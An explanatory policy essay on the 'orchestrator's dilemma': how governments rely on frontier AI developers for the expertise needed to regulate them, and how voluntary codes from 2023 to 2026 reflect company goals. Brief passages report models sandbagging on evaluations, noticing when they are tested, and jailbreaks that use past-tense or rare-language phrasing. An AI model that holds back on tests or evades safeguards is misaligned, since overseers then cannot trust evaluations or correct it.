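# The orchestrator's dilemma: competence versus control in governing frontier AI firms

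## Why governments rely on AI companies in order to govern them

The orchestrator's dilemma is a trade-off a government faces when it pursues a goal through organisations that take part voluntarily. It looks for skilled partners because it cannot do the work alone. But the more it needs their skill, the less it can do when they start to pursue their own goals. Political scientists call the general problem the governor's dilemma, with the government as the "governor" and its partners as "intermediaries". Orchestration, in which the governor can persuade and support intermediaries but cannot command them, is one of the four modes of indirect governance they distinguish.

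With advanced AI, the intermediaries are mostly the companies that the government wants to govern. For example, if an official wants to know whether a new AI model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the people best placed to answer usually work for the company that is about to sell the model.

### What frontier developers build

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as text or code. Most current models learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A model's weights store what it has learned. They are numbers, adjusted repeatedly during training, that set how strongly the parts of the model's network affect one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run or alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, but the leading US companies keep those of their best models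 secret, so outsiders can use these models only on the companies' terms.

A frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses "frontier" in roughly this sense. It is a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

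The definition of frontier AI changes with the technology, but legislators need a stable one. The usual measure is the amount of computation used in training. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, suggests 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations as one possible threshold. Even that threshold needs updating, because developers now also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and a count of training computation doesn't include this. So the government needs technical judgement to decide which companies a rule should cover, before any testing begins.

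There are few of these companies because the work is expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, they expect the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A university can't repeat such a run to check what the company reports about it.

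AI expertise has moved to industry along with the money. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, a Just Security essay written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, reports that academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant ones in 2022. It also reports that around 70% of new PhDs in AI were going into industry, up from about 20% two decades earlier. These figures are a few years old and compare companies with universities rather than ministries, but ministries recruit from the same pool. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on AI regulation, cites a warning of a severe shortage of AI specialists in the US federal government, where pay is too low to attract or keep them.

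AI companies use models internally that are more capable than anything they sell, and some of what a regulator would want to know about these models stays inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that to show a law applies to an internal system, a regulator may need to know how much computation went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for. But the regulator often has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. California and New York have partly addressed this problem by requiring large frontier developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Because the companies write the summaries, the state governments still need people who can judge them.

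### What an official would have to know

In 2025, the safety policy of the frontier developer Anthropic promised that if the company found that a model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it would tighten security, restrict how people could use the model and monitor that use in real time. The promise is sensible, and a government might well want every developer to make it. To tell whether a company has kept it, an official needs to be able to check three pieces of work.

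An evaluation is a systematic assessment of what a model can do, how it can fail or what effects it might have, and evaluators can run one before or after release. The difficult part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester might give the bare model a set of biology problems and record a poor score. The tester then rewrites the prompts, adds a search tool, wraps the model in software that helps it plan and use tools (a "scaffold"), lets it compute for longer and allows it several attempts. The score may rise at each step, although the weights have not changed. Testers do this to avoid underestimating what a model can do, as the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains.

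*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the evaluation group METR in which differences in elicitation changed results on certain multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did. Evaluators also have no obvious point at which to stop improving elicitation. The experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets of text, condensed their earlier work so they could continue, and let them resubmit answers. The paper still presents its results as a conservative lower bound, since more elaborate methods might get more out of the same models.

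A reassuring score may therefore mean that the model can't do the task, that the tester didn't try hard enough, or that the model held back. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed models holding back in experiments, a behavior called "sandbagging", and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. An official with no staff who can rerun the test has to take the company's word for which explanation is right.

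Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious users. Someone has to attack a safeguard to judge it, and the attacks that work are often odd. Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which researchers got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense or in a language that was rare in the training data. Attacks succeed less often than they used to, but still fairly often. A safeguard may still have weaknesses that an attack team didn't find, especially if the team had little time or limited access.

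Testers may need different versions of a model to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. They learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses every question about them. For this reason, developers often give the US government's testers models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can't make such a version of a closed model without the developer's help.

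The evidence still has to be tied together in an argument. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* uses the term "safety case" for an organised argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting where a developer trains or deploys it. In the weapons example, the company might cite its tests to argue that the model lacks some necessary knowledge. Or it might concede that the model has the knowledge and argue that the safeguards would stop a novice from getting at it. A reader needs to recognise that the first argument fails if the elicitation was poor, and that the second fails if someone steals the weights and removes the safeguards.

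Safety cases help a government with few experts because the company writes them, but the government still has to review them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the capacity to do so among the things developers and regulators had not yet built. More generally, Bengio and colleagues find no established way to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable.

Requiring AI companies to publish what they know would help with plain secrecy, for example about training data. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this wouldn't be enough for officials to catch up, because the gap is increasingly between what the systems can do and what their overseers can assess. The paper borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. People with interactional expertise can hold a credible conversation with specialists, and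 people with contributory expertise can do the specialists' work. Regulators of AI mostly have interactional expertise, which the paper expects to become inadequate as systems become harder to understand. The argument is conceptual rather than empirical. Few governments employ people who can run their own evaluations, but those that do have at least a partial answer to it.

### Why governments start with a voluntary code

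A sponsored code is a set of commitments that companies adopt voluntarily at the invitation or with the endorsement of a government or intergovernmental body. One example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to say what they would do as a model approached them. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents setting out such thresholds and responses. Another example is the White House accord that six US companies signed in September 2026, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments.

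The most obvious reason to rely on companies is speed. The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. *From Turing to Tomorrow* predicted in 2025 that by the time the United Kingdom could pass a bill, AI would have advanced at least as much as it did between OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and o3 (2025). A government can revise a code much faster than a statute if the companies agree.

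A code also requires little from the government, mainly because it leaves the details to people who already know them. *Law Proofing the Future* points out that regulators must learn more about an industry when their rules are more prescriptive or the industry is more complex. Whoever writes a statute telling developers how to run a biological evaluation must be able to run one, while the author of a code can ask the company to "assess the risk" and leave the method to its engineers.

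Governments are also unsure what harms AI will cause. If they act early, they may lock in the wrong rules, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Just Security traces the problem to David Collingridge, who observed some fifty years ago that a new technology is easy to control while nobody knows what harm it will do, and hard to control by the time they find out. A voluntary code looks like a way to act early without committing too firmly to rules that may be wrong.

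The last reason is fear of losing investment. According to Just Security, most states worry more about overregulating AI than about underregulating it because they expect strict rules to push innovation elsewhere. Small markets have more cause to worry than large ones. *From Turing to Tomorrow* warns that if the United Kingdom demanded something companies were not already doing, they might leave the British market rather than comply, whereas the EU is big enough that companies may adapt to its rules.

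How much weight this fear deserves is debatable. The same paper argues that most of the economic gain from AI will come from using it rather than developing it, so a country could regulate the handful of frontier developers without giving up much growth. That seems right about growth from adoption, but it would do little to reassure a minister who worries that the best models will become unavailable. The paper recommends basing binding rules on what many companies already do, which would set a high standard without driving them away.

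But a government that follows this advice, whether in a statute or in a code, takes the companies' existing practice as its starting point. That practice may be good, since developers understand their models better than anyone else and only they can change the training data or teach a model to refuse. They also compete, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. This commercial interest influences their advice, and it takes expertise to recognize where. Signing a code also doesn't guarantee that a company will follow it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

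### The public bodies involved

Four public bodies do much of the work of overseeing frontier developers, and they differ a good deal in what they can require.

- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and advises the British and allied governments, but it is not a regulator.
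- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and since autumn 2026 its name has been the NIST *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, where "super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI in general.
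- The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. It supervises the duties that the AI Act, an EU law in force since 2024, places on developers of general-purpose models.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the country's internet regulator. Companies must file generative AI services for the public with it.

### The official's task

In a government that has little or none of this yet, a minister might ask an official to sponsor a code for frontier developers within months. The official would also have a limited budget for competence, which could go to hiring testers, paying outside evaluators or buying computing power, and would have to decide what the government should learn to do for itself.

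Does a government's lack of expertise let developers' goals dominate the codes it sponsors, and which remedies actually reduce its dependence on them? The value of the remedies depends partly on the answer to the first question. If companies would write much the same commitments whether or not the government understood the subject, a testing institute might still be useful, but it would not fix bad codes.

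The official first works out whether the government faces the dilemma at all, since a government that could manage without the companies has much less to fear from them. The official then examines the code closely to see whose goals it serves. After that, the official can measure the gap between the government and the companies in pay, budgets and computing power, and estimate what closing it would cost.

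The official then chooses remedies. The most direct is a state testing institute like the British one, though it needs protection from political pressure within its own government, as the American centre shows. An institute is of little use without models to test, so the official has to negotiate access before release and consider whether to back the request with legal powers, as the EU has done. If the government's own staff can't cover the work, independent evaluators and other governments may help. The official can also consider China's requirement that companies file their services and pass tests, as well as rules simple enough for someone who can't evaluate a model to check.

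## Working out whether a government is in the dilemma

A government may depend heavily on AI companies for some of its work and hardly at all for the rest. Before spending money on testers or lawyers, the official needs to know where the government depends on them and how much trouble that could cause. Political scientists have a theory that helps with this, though they developed it for militias, central banks and international organisations.

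### The trade-off between competence and control

Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2018) begin *The governor's dilemma* by observing that nobody governs alone. The four political scientists set out their theory in this working paper and developed it in the article *Competence versus control* (2019) and a 2020 book of case studies. The governor in their theory can be an elected government, a dictator, a company or the United Nations.

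Governors want intermediaries for their competence, which covers expertise, credibility, legitimacy and operational capacity. A frontier developer has plenty of expertise and the operational capacity to retrain a model or cut off a user. Control means the instruments that keep an intermediary working toward the governor's goals. The governor can choose the intermediary carefully, give it instructions, watch what it does, and punish or dismiss it.

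Competence weakens control because it gives the intermediary leverage over the governor, who would lose a lot if a skilled intermediary left or did the job badly on purpose. Control can also weaken competence. If a government orders developers to run one particular biology test and fines them for departing from it, their specialists may stop looking for better tests and will probably be slower to mention a problem that could lead to a fine. Control can also reduce an intermediary's credibility. For example, investors trust a central bank to hold down inflation partly because ministers can't give it orders.

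A governor that insists on control risks policy failure, in which the intermediary is too weak or too constrained to do the job. If it puts competence first, it risks control failure, in which the intermediary uses its freedom for its own ends.

The Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks from the fifth century to the eighth, are an old example of control failure. They relied on an official called the mayor of the palace, who at first managed the royal household and later ran the administration and led the army. Some mayors were very good at this. Charles Martel governed for his last few years without a king on the throne, and in 751 his son Pippin deposed the last Merovingian and took the crown. A weaker mayor would have been less of a threat to the king, but the king might then have lost the kingdom to someone outside the palace.

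### Four ways of governing through others

Governors differ in how they bring an intermediary in and in how they manage it afterwards. At the start, a governor may grant authority that the intermediary didn't have, or enlist authority that the intermediary already has. Afterwards it may manage the intermediary hierarchically, with orders and sanctions, or do without them. The Global Governance Programme, which hosts the theorists' project page at the European University Institute, combines the two choices in a table of four modes:

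| | Managed with hierarchy | Managed without hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor grants authority** | Delegation | Trusteeship |
| **Governor enlists authority** | Co-optation | Orchestration |

Delegation is the most familiar mode. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* uses an example from New Zealand, where Parliament gives powers to the transport agency, which authorises inspectors to check vehicles. Under trusteeship, the governor also grants authority but lets the intermediary use its own judgement, as with an independent central bank. Co-optation means enlisting someone who already has power and tightly controlling how they use it. China's communist government treats private entrepreneurs roughly this way.

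That leaves orchestration, which relies on persuasion and support. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (2015), an earlier article by the same four authors, adds that the two sides must pursue a joint goal.

A government-sponsored code for AI developers fits orchestration best. The developers already decide how to train and release their models, so the government doesn't grant them any authority, and the code gives it no power to punish a signatory that does badly. If a parliament later attached fines to the same commitments, the arrangement would move towards co-optation. The government would gain control but might lose some of the candour that made the companies useful advisers.

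Weak governors have good reason to orchestrate. International organisations do it often, according to the Global Governance Programme, because giving up control lets them draw on skills they could never command. The researchers were surprised to find that states often welcome this as a way to get some governance without creating a strong institution. Ministers may like a voluntary AI code for the same reason. The G20, a group of large economies, shows the limits of governing without a strong institution. It has repeatedly adopted ambitious plans for financial regulation but never created an intermediary with the power to enforce them.

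### Why better information is not enough

Most scholars analyse such relationships with principal-agent theory. A principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and about their own effort. The agent can use that advantage to slack off or pursue other aims. The usual remedies are inspections, reports and payment by results. On this view, a government that could see everything inside an AI company would have solved most of its problem.

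Abbott and colleagues disagree. They accept that intermediaries often know more than the governor, but they think the deeper problem is power. An intermediary that can deliver large benefits or cause serious trouble keeps its leverage even when the governor has complete information. The last Merovingian kings, for example, knew who commanded the army but had no other army to counter it.

The two theories differ on whether the principal can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) lists this ability among the assumptions of the standard principal-agent model, but a governor that can't manage without the intermediary can't make such an offer convincingly. An economist could fairly reply that some principal-agent models do give the agent more bargaining power, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. It still affects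 what a government should buy, because a government that lacks information should pay for monitoring, while one that lacks power needs some way of doing without the company.

Suppose, for example, that cooperation with a company would be worth 100 (*V*) to the government if the company kept fully to the government's goals. But the company drifts from those goals, perhaps by testing less than it promised, which reduces that value by 30 (*D*). If the cooperation ended, the government's fallback without the company would be worth 20 (*F*).

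At present the government gets *V* − *D*, which is 70. It would get only 20 by ending the cooperation, so it won't end it, and the company can work that out. The threat to leave is credible only if

*F* > *V* − *D*, which is the same as *D* > *V* − *F*.

Here *V* − *F* is 80. The company could let its drift grow from 30 to 80 before the government would do better alone.

If the government pays auditors, and they establish that the drift loses it exactly 30, it still faces a choice between 70 and 20, so their finding changes nothing. If it spends the money on its own testers instead, and they raise its fallback to 75, the ceiling on unpunished drift falls from 80 to 25. The present drift of 30 is then more than the government has to accept, so the company has a reason to reduce it. Raising the fallback, *F*, only to 50 would lower the ceiling to 50, which would give the company no reason to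 reduce its present drift.

Information becomes useful once the fallback is high. With *F* at 75, a government that knows only that it loses between 10 and 50 to drift can't tell whether to stay or leave, and an audit could resolve this. With *F* at 20, it would stay whatever the audit found. In practice the same staff often provide both the information and the fallback, since people who can test a model themselves can also recognise what the company left out.

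The illustration is much simpler than real life, where a government rarely has to choose between full cooperation and none. It can criticise a company in public or withhold a contract, and good information helps with both. It might also punish one company to warn the others, even if doing so leaves the government worse off in that case. But even a credible threat achieves nothing if the company doesn't mind losing the government's cooperation. Nobody can put real numbers on *V*, *D* and *F* for an AI code, so the inequality is more useful for working out what to ask than for calculating an answer.

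### When the trade-off disappears

A governor faces little risk from the trade-off if its ambitions are modest, its power is overwhelming or the intermediary shares its goals.

A government with modest aims doesn't need a very competent intermediary, so it can pick one that is easy to control or do the job itself. For example, if it only wants each developer to publish a safety policy and name an emergency contact, an official can check both online and by phone. The dilemma begins when the government also wants to know whether the policy is any good, because judging that takes more competence.

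A very powerful governor can use competent intermediaries safely because they have too much to lose by defying it. The American and Chinese governments come closest to this position in AI, since the leading developers are on their territory. Most governments are far from it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) points out that states can hold formal authority and still lack the technical means to use it. The problem is worse for many states in the Global South, because they also depend on infrastructure they don't control and face companies with far greater technical and legal resources.

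Shared goals make control less necessary, since an intermediary that wants the same result has little reason to drift. Abbott returned to the subject in a 2021 article on the loyalty of intermediaries. AI developers and governments do share some goals. No developer wants a customer to build a biological weapon with its model, if only because of the consequences for the company. They are more likely to disagree about how much to give up for safety, such as how many weeks to delay a release for more tests or how many legitimate biologists to turn away to stop one dangerous user. Agreement on the general aim is therefore poor evidence that the shared-goals condition holds, and the official needs to look at the points where keeping a promise would cost the company money.

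A company's goals can also change after it signs. A developer that could be patient when it led the field may become less patient once a rival overtakes it.

### How the gap changes over time

A government that could manage without the companies today may be unable to in a few years. Abbott and colleagues argue that the trade-off between competence and control makes indirect governance unstable, both within each mode and between modes. After a control failure, a governor may tighten control until the intermediary becomes less useful, then loosen it again to get the work done.

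The competence gap, the difference between what the intermediary can do and what the governor can do without it, tends to widen when only the intermediary does the work. The ministry's specialists leave for jobs where they can use their skills, and nobody replaces them because the arrangement seems to be going well. Eventually, no one at the ministry can take the work back, or even judge whether another company would do it better. In the earlier illustration, if the fallback dropped from 20 to 10, the ceiling on unpunished drift would rise from 80 to 90.

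Wuttke and colleagues describe a similar process, which they call "failure by success", in governments that use AI for their own administration. Early efficiency gains encourage wider use, human expertise then declines, and the government finds it hard to reverse its decision to use AI.

With frontier AI, the gap can widen even if ministry staff forget nothing, because the models keep changing. Testers who spent a year on other work would know how to get the most out of last year's models, but not necessarily the current ones.

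The gap can also narrow, because governors learn from their intermediaries. An official who sits in on a company's evaluations sees how its staff design them, which results surprise them and what they do next. How much officials can learn this way is uncertain. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the most relevant knowledge is local and tacit, so people can't write all of it down. It includes how users behave, how engineers adjust a system in use, and how a company weighs one aim against another. If this is right, officials will learn more from working beside a company's staff than from reading its summaries.

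The official can look for this in a draft code. A right to watch a test and repeat it could improve the government's fallback over time, but a right to receive a two-page summary probably won't. Companies may resist the first right because anything a government learns to do for itself reduces their leverage.

### How well the theory fits AI companies

The evidence for the theory comes mainly from case studies. In 2017 its authors invited specialists to see whether it could explain puzzles in their own fields. According to the Global Governance Programme, the cases ranged from the eurozone crisis and weapons inspections to colonial empires and the secret police, and the preliminary findings supported the theory. This range suggests that the trade-off isn't limited to one kind of government. But the project looked for cases that existing theories explained badly, so it can't establish how common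 or strong the trade-off is. Regulatory Frontlines recommends the book to managers who outsource regulatory tasks, and there appears to be no published review that rejects its argument.

No published work appears to apply the theory to governments and frontier developers. Wuttke and colleagues come closest, but their agents are AI systems that do administrative work, and the companies that make those systems get little attention. In their UK survey experiment, people read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. Descriptions that stressed risks such as opacity or irreversible dependence sharply reduced both. The experiment measured how citizens feel about dependence, so officials can't use it to determine whether a government has actually lost control.

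*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies the idea of a regulatory intermediary to AI, but gives the role to the companies that provide computing power. An official therefore has to judge how well the idea fits AI developers with little help from the literature.

#### Developers are also the target

The most awkward difference is that governments want developers both to help govern and to be governed. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes a new way of regulating AI, uses a definition in which an intermediary acts with a regulator to affect a target's behaviour. An auditor who inspects a factory fits this definition well. A developer that signs a code and then assesses itself looks more like a target with no intermediary. A critic could call this self-regulation and argue that the problem to worry about is regulatory capture, in which a public agency comes to serve the industry it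 oversees.

That criticism is right about part of what a code covers. When a developer refuses to help with a weapon or bans an account, it is acting as an intermediary that governs its users, and it can do this far better than a ministry could. When a code commits a developer to delaying a release or limiting its internal use of a model, it governs the developer's own behaviour. The company then loses out if the policy succeeds, so it has a standing reason to drift from the policy that an outside auditor wouldn't have. Sorting a code's commitments into these two groups is an easy way to predict where companies will fall short.

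The double role also makes a breakdown worse for the government. If a charity stops helping a government deliver aid, the government loses that help, but if a developer leaves a code, the government loses its help and the developer goes on building models with fewer promises to keep. A fallback has to deal with both problems, so counting the government's own experts will overstate how strong its fallback is. The government is still in the dilemma, because the developer's leverage comes from its competence, which it has whether it is governing its users or itself.

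#### Several developers compete

If one developer stops advising a government on how to run a biological evaluation, the government can at least turn to another, which may be willing to help. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, name Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI as makers of frontier models, and also discuss Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, that publish their models' weights. In the illustration, a second company whose help was worth 75 would raise the fallback to 75 before the government had hired anyone.

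Competition helps much less when the government needs access to a particular model. Only Anthropic can supply a version of its closed model without safeguards, and advice from Google is no substitute. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because a government with the staff and computers can test them without the developer's permission. Competition also helps less when the companies have interests in common. If they all think a testing requirement is too expensive, changing advisers won't give the government a very different opinion.

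#### Governments have powers they may not use

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that states still have formidable power over markets, infrastructure and companies, even though private firms decide what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. A ministry that sponsors a code may therefore be able to use the law if persuasion fails, which puts it in a better position than a charity or a small UN agency that tries to orchestrate the same companies.

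The US government used such a power in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) dates the directive to 12 June and reports that it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In response, the company disabled both models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review of the national security concerns.

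A government with the right powers can force a leading model off the market very quickly, but an export restriction can't make the developer's engineers test more carefully or tell an official what worries them. The restriction in this case also cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning. Ministers would hesitate to do that over moderate drift, such as an evaluation that took two days when the company had promised ten. The company knows this and can take the threat less seriously. Once a government has stopped a model, it also has to decide when to let it back, which again requires people who can judge the model.

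The episode adds a second dependence for governments elsewhere, which rely on the developer's home state as well as on the developer. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is now a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. A European ministry could have excellent relations with an American developer and still lose access to its model because of a decision in Washington.

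Governments may also decline to use their powers. Chesterman's example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, under which the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. The same administration later provided for government scrutiny of models before release because of concern about cyberattacks, but it made that scrutiny voluntary. A company will look at this kind of record when it decides how seriously to take a threat. When estimating the fallback, the official should count only the powers that ministers would use.

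### Questions for diagnosing dependence

Because dependence varies so much from one task to another, a single verdict on the whole code would hide most of what the official needs to know. It is better to put these questions to each commitment separately:

- What does the government need from the company here: advice, access to a model, or a change in the company's own behaviour?
- If the company stopped cooperating tomorrow, what could the government still do within three months, and which members of staff would do it?
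- Could another developer, an outside evaluator or an allied government supply the same thing?
- Which legal powers apply, have ministers ever used them, and who else would suffer if they did?
- Does keeping the commitment cost the company money, or time against its rivals?
- How badly would the company have to behave before the government was better off ending the arrangement? If nobody can describe a realistic case, the government is dependent.
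- Can the government's own staff do more of this work unaided than they could a year ago?

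## Checking whose goals a sponsored code serves

Once the official knows where the government depends on AI companies, the next job is to read the code. The wording alone rarely shows whose goals it serves, since a promise to manage serious risks could describe a demanding new programme or whatever the company was already doing. These questions get further:

- Who wrote the first draft, and who could change it?
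- Which commitments went beyond what the companies already did?
- What did the drafters remove or soften, and at whose request?
- Who checks whether the companies comply?
- What happens to a company that doesn't?

The official should also write down what the government wants before any company sends a draft. Otherwise the official can easily mistake what the government got for what it asked for. The record also helps separate the companies' influence from the sponsor's own choices, because a weak code may be enough for a minister who mainly wants to reassure voters.

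### Four codes

Governments have sponsored several codes for frontier developers since 2023, and four of them are worth putting through these questions.

| Code | Date and sponsor | Companies | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023, Biden administration | 7 at first, later 16 | Test models before release, protect unreleased weights, mark AI-generated audio and images |
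| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023, G7 | Open to any developer | Eleven actions on testing, security, public reporting and related matters |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024, United Kingdom and South Korea | 16 at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and hold a model back if the company can't keep the risk below them |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | September 2026, Trump administration | 6 | Set up four layers of controls and audits |

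The last of these goes by two names. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the one in the table, while the administration mostly calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four steps:

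1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the response.

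### Who wrote the draft

The 2026 accord is the clearest case of a company drafting its own commitments. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch the following week, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Stan relies on reports by Semafor and Politico, whose sources were anonymous. But *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg publicly told journalists the company leaders had drafted a list of principles. Administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch, though nobody has published what they changed.

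The Biden White House negotiated the 2023 commitments with the companies, and neither side published its drafts. Governments officially wrote the Hiroshima code, but it repeats most of the White House list. An official who saw only the G7's name on the October code would not know that companies had already accepted most of its substance in Washington in July.

Using a drafter from outside both government and industry doesn't settle whose goals a code serves either. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that they were drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States. Any drafter who needs the companies' signatures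 has to write something they will sign. Still, the first draft matters because everyone else has to argue for changing it, which takes more expertise than agreeing to it.

### What the code added

Where the 2023 commitments concerned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they didn't oblige OpenAI to do anything more about GPT-4. Some of the promised work also wasn't new. OpenAI, for instance, had already brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release. The companies had more to do to fulfill their promise to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, because the available methods were immature.

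The same commitment can require much more change from some companies than from others. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks with risk thresholds in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the Seoul summit, so these three promised in Seoul to do roughly what they were already doing. Most of the other signatories had to write a framework from scratch. The official therefore has to compare the text with each company's practice separately, using documents from before the negotiations began.

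The companies had also already taken or promised some of the steps in the 2026 accord, as the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) points out. OpenAI's board, for example, has had a safety committee since 2024. Such a committee may be a bigger change for a company like Nvidia, which is mainly a chipmaker.

The accord also omits a promise that all six companies made in the Seoul process, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. None of the accord's four steps requires a company to stop. This would be easier to defend if someone in government were still holding the companies to the Seoul promise, because the accord would then add auditors and board committees to that promise without replacing it.

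### What the drafters left out

Outsiders can rarely tell what was dropped from a voluntary code during drafting, because sponsors rarely publish drafts. The EU is an exception. It released successive drafts of its code of practice.

If there are no drafts, the official can compare the final text with what people were publicly proposing at the time. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most powerful models and require independent audits of whether they met safety standards. Two months later the White House commitments included testing by outside experts but no audit of compliance. This doesn't prove that anyone removed an audit requirement, but the idea was available and at least one signatory had publicly supported it, which would be a good reason to ask the negotiators what happened.

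An official running the negotiations can do much better by keeping every draft and asking companies to put their objections in writing. The verbs deserve particular attention. In agreeing on dates in December 2026, the signatories of that year's accord undertook to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. But The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as announcing only that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027, so a company whose committee misses that date won't have broken a promise.

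### Who checks, and what a breach costs

The White House commitments of 2023 did not provide for an inspector. Since 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has run a reporting system for the Hiroshima code. About twenty organisations filled in its first questionnaire. The OECD publishes their answers but doesn't verify them. In Seoul, the companies promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, so a company could keep this promise by stating that no outsiders take part.

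Breaching any of these codes carries no penalty of its own. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a company that breaks a public promise. But it would need a promise specific enough to be false, and a vaguely drafted code is less likely to contain one.

Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding". Scribner and colleagues report that the phrase rested on the argument that the companies have a great deal to lose if something goes wrong and will police one another. This argument has some merit, because a developer's rivals have the expertise to spot a bad evaluation and a commercial reason to point it out. But they may prefer to keep quiet, since a scandal at one company makes regulation of all of them more likely.

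The accord provides for an external auditor, but the company chooses and hires it, and the text doesn't define who qualifies. Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells such audits, makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO*.

On the day of the signing, Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes this as a board he was considering, with no members named. The follow-up to the accord has come from a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's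 council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

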